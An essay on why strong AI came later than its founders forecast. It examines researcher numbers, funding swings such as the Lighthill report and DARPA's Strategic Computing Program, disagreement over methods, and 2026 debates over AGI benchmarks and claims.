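# Obstacles to Progress in Strong Artificial Intelligence: Researchers, Funding, Disagreement and Social Attitudes

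## What is strong AI, and who says it came slowly?

Strong artificial intelligence (strong AI) is a machine that can learn and reason at least as well as a human across the full range of problems people deal with. Building one was the original aim of AI research, which began as a field in 1956, and several of its founders expected to succeed within about twenty years. They didn't, and people who wanted strong AI have since blamed four obstacles: too few researchers, weak and unstable funding, disagreement about goals and methods, and discouraging attitudes among scientists and the public. Others think the main cause was slow computers or missing ideas. If they are right, the four obstacles could have been real but made little difference.

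### Terms

Since the 2000s, the usual name for strong AI has been artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) trace the term to 2002, when Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Voss chose it for the title of a book. The paper defines AGI as computer systems that adapt largely on their own and have the general cognitive abilities typical of humans, including abstraction, analogy and planning, though other people define it differently.

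The opposite of strong AI is narrow AI, a system for one task or one kind of task. IBM's Deep Blue, which became famous as a chess champion in 1997, is a standard example. Voss and Jovanović think most of the intelligence in narrow AI belongs to the programmer, who works out how to solve the problem. A general system would have to work that out for itself.

The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" in another sense in 1980, for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind, a claim he rejected. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* separates the question of whether machines can think at all from the question of whether their intelligence can reach or pass the human level. Searle's strong AI is an answer to the first. Human-level ability would not settle that question, since a machine might do every job a person can do without our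 knowing whether it has a mind. Nor is such ability needed to settle it, since a machine with the mind of an insect would be enough. Budgets and numbers of researchers bear on the second question, so the lateness that needs explaining is that of strong AI in the human-level sense.

For decades most of the field worked on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules and reasons over them. The Logic Theorist, an early symbolic program, proved 38 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Expert systems are symbolic programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow field. MYCIN, for example, diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood with rules its builders drew from interviews with diagnosticians. A neural network instead consists of many simple connected units, and training on data adjusts the strength of the connections. Voss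 and Jovanović, following a scheme from DARPA, the US military's research agency, say symbolic methods dominated until about 2010 and neural networks took over from about 2012.

### The early forecasts

Progress can only be called slow relative to a schedule, and the schedule for strong AI came from a few very confident people. Herbert Simon, who co-wrote the Logic Theorist program, said in a 1957 talk that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. His most quoted forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this line to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and machines were far from meeting the forecast in either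 year.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had human-level intelligence in mind. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment, face-to-face service and some unstructured problem solving. This weakens the forecast less than it seems to, because comparative advantage depends on relative cost, and a person may keep a job that a machine could also do. Simon distinguished what would be technologically possible from what would make economic sense, and his technological claim, read literally, covers all human work.

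Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". That quotation seems undisputed, but a bolder one often cited with it is doubtful. In a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and later called the quotation made up. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described a machine ready to roam the moon for months when, according to a later history, it could barely get down a straight corridor. The 1970 quotation is therefore best left out of the evidence. The 1967 prediction is still usable, although "a generation" is imprecise and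 puts the deadline somewhere in the 1990s.

The mathematician I. J. Good gave more precise dates, which moved later over time. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years.

These men may not have been typical. Muehlhauser points out that the great majority of early AI publications contain no forecast, and that sceptics may have had less reason to print one. The earliest survey he found suggests a more divided field. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. About 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. Strong AI is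 decades late by Simon's forecast, but the largest group in the survey did not expect it before 2022. In Muehlhauser's reading, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the excitement of the early 1980s was about commercially useful expert systems.

### The complaint

Voss and Jovanović make one of the most direct cases against the field. Their short answer to the question in their title is that no project has combined the right theory with enough money. Their longer answer includes several criticisms, some of which fit the four obstacles better than others.

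The charge of scarce effort is that only a tiny number of the tens of thousands of people working in AI work directly on AGI. That number depends a good deal on the method of counting. One measure behind the charge counts only work that forms a clearly identified step in a detailed overall plan for AGI, which excludes all research on generative AI (the kind that produces text and images). Somebody who thinks generative models are a route to AGI would count the same people and get a much larger number.

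The next obstacle is poor funding. Voss and Jovanović complain that focused AGI development never attracted much money. They mean mainly work on cognitive architectures, which are designs that try to put all the essential structures of a mind into one working system. But they concede that no such project has shown enough commercial promise to be widely adopted, and that the existing ones are too modular and inefficient and lack a deep theory of learning. It is therefore unclear whether poor funding caused the weak results or resulted from them.

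Voss and Jovanović's charge that the field uses the wrong methods belongs with the obstacle of disagreement over goals and methods, but it fits awkwardly because it implies that the field needed more disagreement. They say almost all the leading experts come from statistics, mathematics or formal logic and agree on a statistical approach that the two think cannot reach AGI.

They think bad incentives reward publications, demonstrations and benchmark scores over progress towards AGI. This problem belongs under attitudes among scientists. They don't cite public hostility as an obstacle, and they doubt that hardware is still a major bottleneck.

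They say that such factors have "undoubtedly" slowed progress, but they don't test this claim. For example, they don't compare a well-funded period with a poorly funded one or estimate how much time was lost. They also have a stake in the answer, since they recommend their own cognitive architecture as the remedy. The charges may be true, but they are best treated as hypotheses.

### General capability in late 2026

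In 2023, when it was still natural to ask why AGI was taking so long, Voss and Jovanović thought it extremely unlikely that large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would become AGI with relatively minor enhancements. Three years later, some of the loudest complaints are that AI is advancing too quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, in 2027. He describes himself as "scared, sad, and angry", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

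Much of the argument about pace depends on a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models tasks that people have also done and rates each task by how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon of the best models on METR's original plot doubled every four months, which is an eightfold increase per year.

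The trend seems more reliable than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) cautions that doublings are not all equally difficult. Difficulty for AI systems barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

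METR's results also depend on which tasks it can score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI systems handling far shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark trend implies, and that the gap is growing.

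People disagree about whether any current system qualifies as AGI. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man specified a definition or a test. No test is generally accepted. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up and 99.9% under one that preserves its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, warns against treating even a perfect score as proof of AGI.

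The dispute sharpened in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) after a day of computer checking. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project, but that Anthropic's model Claude made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about twenty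 hours of practice.

How much LeCun's reply matters depends on how AGI is defined. Voss and Jovanović require human-level cognition but explicitly not human-level senses or dexterity, so clumsiness would not disqualify a system under their definition. The twenty hours might, because the definition also requires a system to learn quickly and keep learning. The historical question remains either way, because strong AI missed Simon's deadline by at least four decades if Astra is AGI, and by longer if it isn't.

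### Three tests for an obstacle

For each of the four obstacles, we need to establish whether it was present, whether it reduced the amount of work on strong AI, and whether removing it would have brought results sooner.

Historical records can often show whether an obstacle was present. Judging how it affected the amount of work on strong AI takes more care, because strong AI is only one part of AI. A boom in expert systems could bring laboratories more money and people while adding little to work on general intelligence, and a cut to AI overall could leave the few people doing that work unaffected.

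The third test requires judging what would have happened if the obstacle had been absent and everything else had stayed the same, which we cannot observe. Suppose twice as many people had worked on strong AI in 1970. They would have saved time if a shortage of people was holding the field up. But if nobody had a working design, or no computer of the day could have run one, they might only have produced more programs that fell short. John McCarthy, who named the field, took roughly this view in 1977. In a joke that Muehlhauser quotes, he said strong AI would need 1.7 Einsteins but only 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, and that the Einsteins had to come first.

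A simple before-and-after comparison can't show which change made AI more capable in recent years. Money and staff grew enormously, but computing power and data also grew, and neural networks displaced symbolic methods. Better evidence comes from cases where one factor changed and the others mostly didn't, or from estimates of how much extra output a field gets from extra people. The size of the effect also matters, since an obstacle that added two years explains very little of a delay of more than forty.

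## Were there too few researchers?

The complaint that there were too few researchers could mean that AI as a whole was short of people, or that hardly anyone in AI was trying to build general intelligence. The field was tiny in the 1950s but had thousands of people by the mid-1980s. Researchers openly aiming at general intelligence still numbered only in the hundreds or low thousands in 2020.

### Researchers in AI as a whole

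Nobody has counted AI researchers consistently since the 1950s, so a long series has to combine sources that measure different things. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, describes the first AI groups. The historian Thomas Haigh collected figures for the 1970s in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM). The sources for the 1980s are a 1985 membership notice from AAAI, the main US society for AI, and *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits*, an account of its trade show. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* covers 2025.

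| Date | Count | Who the count covers | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 1950s | up to 10 | Professors, programmers and graduate students at MIT's AI project | National Research Council |
| 1969 | about 620 | Members of SIGART, a special interest group for AI | Communications of the ACM |
| 1973 | 1,241 | SIGART members | Communications of the ACM |
| 1977 | nearly 1,000 | Registrants at the international AI conference | Communications of the ACM |
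| Mid-1978 | 3,500 | SIGART members | Communications of the ACM |
| Early 1985 | 8,651 | AAAI members | AAAI |
| 1986 | about 5,100 | People at the AAAI conference, which had a large trade show | *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits* |
| 2025 | 6,290 | People at the AAAI conference | Stanford HAI |
| 2025 | 26,380 | People at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference | Stanford HAI |
| 2025 | 101,120 | Attendances at major AI conferences | Stanford HAI |
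| 2025 | 220,520 | AI authors and inventors in the US | Stanford HAI |

The MIT project began with a verbal agreement. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, then assistant professors of mathematics, got a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine from the university's electronics laboratory, and agreed in return to supervise some of its six mathematics graduate students. At Carnegie Tech, later Carnegie Mellon University, Herbert Simon worked with Allen Newell and several students. Newell completed the school's first AI doctorate in 1957. Only about 20 people attended the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that launched the field, and most stayed briefly, according to Haigh's slides for *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*.

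The field was small and certainly short of people, but it quickly produced its first results, which the National Research Council calls outstanding. They included the Logic Theorist and LISP, a programming language that AI researchers used for decades.

SIGART was the artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the US society for computer scientists. SIGART's membership grew by about 23% a year between 1973 and 1978, until it included one ACM member in eleven. Haigh takes this as evidence against any broad decline in AI during those years, although people often describe the mid-1970s as an AI winter.

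SIGART's members were not necessarily researchers, since anyone in computing with an interest in AI could join. Its bulletin later described a field with a few prominent laboratories, many places with a handful of staff, and some people scattered across other specialities who thought AI might be relevant to them. The conference figure of nearly 1,000 in 1977 is probably closer to the number of active researchers, although the conference drew people from many countries.

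The 1980s counts have the same problem, but worse. AAAI's membership rose by 15% in the first three months of 1985. Its 1986 conference had 110 commercial exhibitors, and many of the people there had come to buy or sell software. In *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* (2005), Buchanan, a founding member and later president of the society, credits the expert-systems boom with raising attendance.

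Even so, research also grew. The conference's organisers, Kehler, Rosenschein and colleagues (1986), received 817 papers, about twice as many as in 1984. They accepted 187, after turning down those that simply applied existing technology.

Estimates of growth since then depend heavily on which count one uses. Measured by the AAAI conference alone, the field barely grew, since that meeting was only 23% bigger in 2025 than in 1986. NeurIPS, where much of the work on neural networks appears, was more than four times as large. The attendance total of 101,120 includes online participants and counts people once for each conference they attended.

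Stanford HAI's count of authors and inventors is the broadest. It comes from a data company that looks for people with visible output in AI, such as papers, datasets or new models. The count for the United States and the 20 other countries on its chart is about 523,000. This excludes China, which contributed to 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024. About 42% of the US group, or roughly 93,000 people, hold a doctorate, though not necessarily in AI.

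Women make up about 28% of the US authors and inventors, and their share has barely changed since 2010 in almost every country on the list. If as many women as men had entered the field in the US, the pool there would be 45% larger, at about 319,000. This assumes the extra women would not have displaced any men, which is doubtful when the number of posts is limited.

AI as a whole therefore had too few researchers at first, but their number grew fairly steadily. Membership of the leading AI society, first SIGART and then AAAI, rose about sevenfold from 1973 to 1985, though much of the later growth was in expert systems. If a shortage of researchers delayed strong AI after about 1980, it was probably a shortage of people working on that goal.

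### Researchers aiming at general intelligence

Research under the name AGI began on a very small scale. About 40 researchers attended the first AGI workshop in 2006, according to *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that the computer scientist Wang (2007) still updates. They agreed that intelligence should be studied as a whole but disagreed about what AGI was and how to build it. Their view wasn't widely accepted in mainstream AI, so they started their own conference in 2008 and a journal in 2009.

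The fullest counts since then come from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) identified 72 active projects, up from 45 in the institute's 2017 survey. Most of the increase came from a better search. Using the new information, the researchers found that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017.

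They looked for projects in the AGI journal and conference papers, in earlier surveys, on the web, and in databases of companies and open-source software. A project counted if it said it was trying to build AGI, or was doing research to build something generally considered to be AGI. It also needed some public activity in the previous three years, such as a paper or a blog post, though this didn't have to show technical progress. Projects that claimed to work on AGI but showed little other activity went on a separate list.

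Some of these rules lower the total and others raise it. The search was mostly in English and couldn't find secret projects, so the researchers call 72 a lower bound. But a project that had closed in 2019 still counted as active in 2020. Some people also led or started more than one project. Ben Goertzel led both OpenCog and SingularityNET, for example, and Henry Markram started both Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project.

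Most of the projects were very small. Fitzgerald and colleagues sorted them into five size classes, using approximate numbers of full-time staff along with signs such as funding and publications. These classes allow a rough estimate of how many people were involved:

| Full-time staff per project | Projects | Low total | High total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 or fewer | 30 | 30 | 150 |
| 5 to 15 | 23 | 115 | 345 |
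| 15 to 30 | 13 | 195 | 390 |
| 30 to 50 | 2 | 60 | 100 |
| 50 or more | 4 | 200 | 2,000 |
| **All projects** | **72** | **600** | **2,985** |

The low total assumes one person in each of the smallest projects and uses the bottom of the range for every other class. The high total uses the top of each range, but the largest class has no upper limit. According to the survey, the biggest projects had over 100 times the staff of the smallest, so the table uses 500 people for each project in that class, which is 100 times a staff of five. Two-thirds of the high total comes from that guess. The other 68 projects together had somewhere between 400 and 1,000 people.

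The best single guess is that this was about 1% of the field, within a range of 0.1% to 6%. Dividing 600 and 2,985 by the 523,000 authors and inventors gives 0.1% to 0.6%, and dividing them by the 101,120 conference attendances gives 0.6% to 3%. Both divisors are from 2025, when the field was larger than in 2020, so the shares need adjusting upward. AI publications grew about two and a half times from 2013 to 2024, and at that pace a field grows by about half in five years. Doubling the shares is therefore a generous correction, and it raises the top of the range to 6%.

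That supports Voss and Jovanović's charge that very few people in AI work on AGI. (Voss's own project, AGi3, is among the 72.) A large reservation is that Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects that worked only on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, unless the developers explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues explain that deep learning would otherwise have dominated the results.

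The case for including deep learning has become stronger since 2020. OpenAI, one of the four largest projects in the survey, released ChatGPT in 2022. Even Wang, who insists that AGI and large language models are not the same thing, now lists ChatGPT among his representative AGI projects. If everyone building large language models counts, the workforce is far larger than the 2020 figures imply. But this mainly changes the count for recent years, because there were no large language models in 2006, and the 40 people at a workshop that year were a large part of the group working openly on AGI.

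The survey also gives a reason to doubt that a general lack of AI researchers kept these projects small. Interest in AI grew a great deal between 2017 and 2020, yet the number of AGI projects hardly changed, and the number at universities fell from 21 to 15. New people were entering AI, but few of them joined these projects. They may have [avoided AGI](#) because they thought the goal was premature or because it offered poor career prospects.

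A project could also end when one person left, because with so few staff, nobody was in place to take over. Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute the fall in university projects mainly to the departure of their leaders. They trace five departures: Itamar Arel went into industry, Joscha Bach joined the AI Foundation, Stuart Shapiro retired, Pat Langley moved to another university, and Claes Strannegård switched to a different AGI project. Moves to industry therefore explain only part of the fall.

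### The training bottleneck

Money can quickly move researchers between employers, but training new ones takes years and requires experienced supervisors. Suppose a professor trains one doctoral student a year and would otherwise have stayed at the university for another fifteen years. A company that hires the professor gains one experienced researcher now, but the field could lose fifteen new ones later unless colleagues take on the students.

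The early field depended on very few such teachers. Of the nine invited papers at the 1977 international conference, six came from Simon, Minsky, McCarthy, two of Simon's former students and a student of one of those two. Seven AI textbooks came out between 1971 and 1977, and Haigh found that all eight of their authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford. Losing a few professors at these places would have mattered much more than the same loss in an older subject.

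By the early 1980s people were worried that computer science as a whole had too few researchers. Peter Denning, then president of the ACM, titled his 1981 letter to members *Eating Our Seed Corn*. He was concerned that companies were hiring the professors and graduate students who would otherwise have taught the next generation. *A Discipline in Crisis*, a report by Denning and colleagues the same year, warned that universities were producing far fewer doctorates than employers wanted. Edward Feigenbaum, a leader in expert systems, was one of its authors.

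The US government also saw a shortage of AI researchers. According to the National Research Council, one of the four main goals of DARPA's Strategic Computing Program, announced in 1983, was to develop more scientists in AI and high-performance computing by paying for more graduate research. These extra scientists might not have worked on strong AI, however, and the programme's main projects were military applications such as a self-driving land vehicle.

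The best-known attempt to measure the damage covers a later wave of AI professors who left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), the economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin compared students at universities that lost more of these professors with students at universities that lost fewer. The first group founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect appeared when the departing professors had tenure, worked at top universities or specialised in deep learning. Gofman and Jin think the most likely explanation is that the students learned less about AI.

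Companies don't choose professors at random, so a university that lost several might have differed from the others in ways that also affected its students. Gofman and Jin looked for such differences in the universities and their cities, and concluded that these differences were unlikely to explain the result. A bigger limitation for the question of strong AI is that the study measures start-ups, so a student who joined a large laboratory to work on general intelligence instead of founding a company would be counted as a loss.

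The departures didn't stop the field from growing. AI publications rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, and Stanford HAI reports that universities still produced 68% of them. Some professors may also have gotten more done after leaving, because companies could give them larger computers and teams of engineers. The departures may have sped up research in the short run while reducing the supply of new researchers later.

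### Who is scarce in 2026?

Competition for some researchers has become extreme. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman runs a rival company and the offers were private, so his account deserves some caution. But almost none of the hundreds of thousands of AI authors and inventors get offers anywhere near that size, which suggests that companies are short of particular researchers rather than of researchers in general.

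Large computing budgets help explain the high pay. If a company spends $10 billion on computing, someone who can make its use 1% more efficient saves it $100 million. Few people have shown they can do this at the largest scale, since few have had the chance. A company may also pay to learn how a competitor works or to keep someone from joining one, so high pay doesn't prove that the person would bring strong AI much closer.

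Falling migration is making it harder for US employers to recruit from abroad. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. These figures imply that for every 100 people who moved in 2017, about 55 moved in the year before the latest count and 11 in the latest year. Part of this sudden drop may be an artefact, because the data rely on people's visible output and recent movers may take time to show up.

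Visa rules are an obvious possible cause of the fall in arrivals. However, the US government introduced a $100,000 payment for many new applications for the H-1B, a visa for skilled workers, only in September 2025. Arrivals had already fallen a long way by then, which limits how much this change can explain. Researchers who stay in Toronto or Zurich can still do research there, so the loss to worldwide progress is the extra work they could have done in the US, which has by far the most data centres.

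Companies now do most of the work that needs the largest computers, although universities write most of the papers. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 87 came from industry, one from academia and most of the rest from collaborations between the two. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand, for reasons such as record performance or many citations, so the list is not complete.

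Universities can still teach students the mathematics of neural networks, but they usually can't offer practice in training a model on tens of thousands of chips. Companies can, but they publish less about how they do it. In 2025, 80 of the 95 notable models came out without their training code. Today's shortage of experienced people therefore stems partly from who had access to large computers a few years ago.

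Long before language models, even capable researchers needed access to expertise and computing power. In 1970 James and Janet Baker, graduate students at Rockefeller University, became interested in computer speech recognition. The National Research Council says they moved to Carnegie Mellon because Rockefeller had neither experts in the subject nor enough computing power. Their statistical method soon outperformed its competitors there. When they took the work to IBM, their program still took about an hour to decode a single spoken sentence.

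One comparison suggests, however, that skilled people can make up for part of a disadvantage in scale. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, gets results comparable to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Stanford HAI credits careful selection and cleaning of the training data. The comparison covers only some benchmarks, and Grok 4 was not the best model available by 2026.

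## How unstable was the funding?

Histories of AI usually describe two funding collapses, one in the mid-1970s and one in the late 1980s. The second slump was real, although US government spending on AI was still rising in 1988. The evidence for the first comes mainly from Britain and a few American laboratories, which kept most of their money but had less freedom in spending it. That loss of freedom mattered for strong AI because few funders ever paid for general intelligence as a goal in itself.

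### The Pentagon's generous years

The field began with very little funding. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, about $90,000 in today's money. According to the National Research Council, the grant mainly covered the academics' summer salaries and expenses, while companies paid for their own researchers. The foundation's officers were sceptical at first and pressed the organisers to invite a wider range of people.

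The armed forces were already paying for other early work. The Air Force funded almost all of the Logic Theorist through the RAND Corporation, a think tank, and the Navy funded the laboratory where Frank Rosenblatt developed perceptrons, the most important early neural networks. Military funding was common in other fields too. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that military agencies supplied about 80% of all federal research and development money in the 1950s.

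Funding grew much larger after 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later renamed DARPA) opened an office for computing research. Project MAC, an MIT programme to let many people share one computer, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI. That was roughly $770,000 a year, about a hundred times the Dartmouth grant.

ARPA also attached few conditions. J. C. R. Licklider, the office's first director, funded groups he knew without holding a formal competition or requiring them to promise specific results. For the first 10 to 15 years, Minsky, McCarthy and Newell could treat their research as essentially free of immediate applications. Philip Agre, who trained at MIT, later wrote that if AI was a servant of the military, it had "a wildly indulgent master".

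Most of this money went to MIT and Stanford, but Carnegie Mellon and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) also received large sums. Haigh adds that the National Science Foundation, the main civilian alternative, made few grants for computing research in the 1950s and 1960s. A researcher whom ARPA turned down therefore had few other sources of funding.

Machine translation researchers had already suffered from relying on so few funders. In 1966 a scientific panel sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA issued a damning report on the field's progress, and American funding for it dried up.

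Funding conditions for the rest of AI tightened from 1969. Lawrence Roberts, the new head of ARPA's computing office, gave AI its own budget line, which he had to justify to the Pentagon and Congress. That November, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the military to research of "direct and apparent" use for specific military functions. (Haigh dates the restriction to 1973, but the National Research Council cites the 1969 statute.) AI funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did not fall much, but ARPA wanted more interim reports and more tangible results.

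### The Lighthill report

In Britain, university AI research depended mainly on the Science Research Council. Its head, Brian Flowers, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. Lighthill wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* in 1972, and the council published it in 1973.

Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or working out the structure of chemicals. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was a "bridge" between the two and consisted mainly of building robots. He used "robot" for any device or program that imitated human abilities without doing useful work, so a program that talked about toy blocks would count.

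He thought that automation and brain research had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. He believed the bridge between them had failed, and that without it there was no reason to treat AI as a single field.

His main technical argument concerned the combinatorial explosion. A program that searches for a solution by trying sequences of steps soon has too many to try. With ten choices at each step, there are a million sequences of six steps and a trillion of twelve. A computer a thousand times faster could look only three steps further in the same time. Lighthill observed that programs avoided this problem only when people supplied detailed knowledge of a particular problem. Chess programs, for example, depended on human judgements about what makes a position good. He concluded that a general-purpose program, which he called AI's "coveted long-term goal", was as remote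 as ever.

Lighthill was therefore rejecting strong AI in particular. He expected the field to split over the next 25 years. Automation would move closer to engineering and brain research closer to biology, while the bridge between them would lose prestige and then money. But he made no costed recommendations, and the published version of his report omits his comments on British projects.

The council printed the survey in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) with four replies, which did not form a united defence. In *What is science for?*, which draws on Lighthill's papers and other archives, the historian Agar (2020) notes that the computer scientist Roger Needham basically agreed with Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh University agreed that AI's main value lay in explaining human thought, but wanted more attention to the mind's software and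 less to the brain's hardware.

Donald Michie, who led the robotics work at Edinburgh, had the most to lose. He complained for years that Lighthill was unqualified, had worked too fast and had consulted too few experts, especially abroad. Lighthill described the report as a personal view formed in two months, and his expenses show 39 days of work. However, he listed about 50 people who had helped him, including Michie, Minsky and McCarthy.

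McCarthy replied more fundamentally in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey”*. He objected that Lighthill's categories left out AI's main scientific aim, which was to study how information and problem solving are structured, whether the solver is a person, an animal or a machine. He also pointed out that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had developed many methods for reducing it.

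But McCarthy conceded that AI research had been only moderately successful so far. He complained that many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how, and that inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions that failed. McCarthy and Lighthill thus agreed that nobody had found a good general method, but they disagreed about whether funders should keep paying people to look for one.

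### What Britain cut

The council may have wanted a critical report. Agar found that it gave Lighthill early guidance, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions the council's concerns about costs. Haigh goes further, saying the report's specific purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Howe, who later led the department and knew the people involved, writes in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that the council ordered the review because it had learned of serious conflict among Edinburgh's senior AI staff. These explanations are compatible, and they suggest that Michie might have lost support even without Lighthill's report.

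Edinburgh was then one of the few AI centres in the world, so trouble there mattered for the whole country. In 1974 the university replaced its School of Artificial Intelligence with a single department and a separate unit for Michie, and Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) describes the years after the report as a lean time for AI in the UK. By 1979 the department had only four academic staff.

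It isn't clear how much money the council withheld, and a shortage of money doesn't explain all the department's staff losses. The psychologist Richard Gregory, one of the original leaders, left in 1970, before the review began. Two other researchers, Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, stayed at Edinburgh but moved to the university's computer science group in 1979.

There is good evidence that the AI department at Edinburgh had become too small by 1982. Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI that year and, Agar reports, recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Needham's view carries weight because he had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973. Lighthill, however, claimed in 1982 that his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish. The small department did produce important work, such as David Warren's version of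 Prolog, a programming language for logical reasoning.

### The boom and bust of the 1980s

Competition with Japan brought funding back. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, aimed to build computers that could reason logically and communicate in ordinary language. Most accounts put its budget at around 50 billion yen over ten years, or a few hundred million dollars. The project drew heavily on Prolog, which a poorly funded department in Edinburgh had helped to develop.

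It greatly affected spending elsewhere. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how Edward Feigenbaum, the expert-systems pioneer, persuaded Americans that Japan might overtake them in computing as it had in televisions. Europe started a research programme called ESPRIT, and Britain launched the Alvey programme in 1983. According to Howe, Alvey money helped Edinburgh's AI department grow from 4 to 15 academic staff.

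The American government's main response was the Strategic Computing Program. DARPA announced it in 1983 and committed $1 billion over ten years. The plan included an automated assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army and a battle-management system for the Navy. DARPA assumed that existing methods in expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved.

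The National Research Council gives federal spending on AI research with and without the programme, so subtraction shows how much the programme added (in millions of dollars):

| Year | Basic research | Applied research outside Strategic Computing | Strategic Computing | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1984 | 44.1 | 12.5 | 49.0 | 105.6 |
| 1985 | 63.1 | 31.0 | 63.0 | 157.1 |
| 1986 | 81.5 | 54.5 | 116.0 | 252.0 |
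| 1987 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 92.0 | 257.0 |
| 1988 | 86.0 | 73.0 | 115.0 | 274.0 |

Total spending grew 2.6 times in four years, and the applied share rose from 58% to 69%. About 60% of Strategic Computing's money went to industry. More than 20 of its 30 prime contractors in software or AI were established defence companies.

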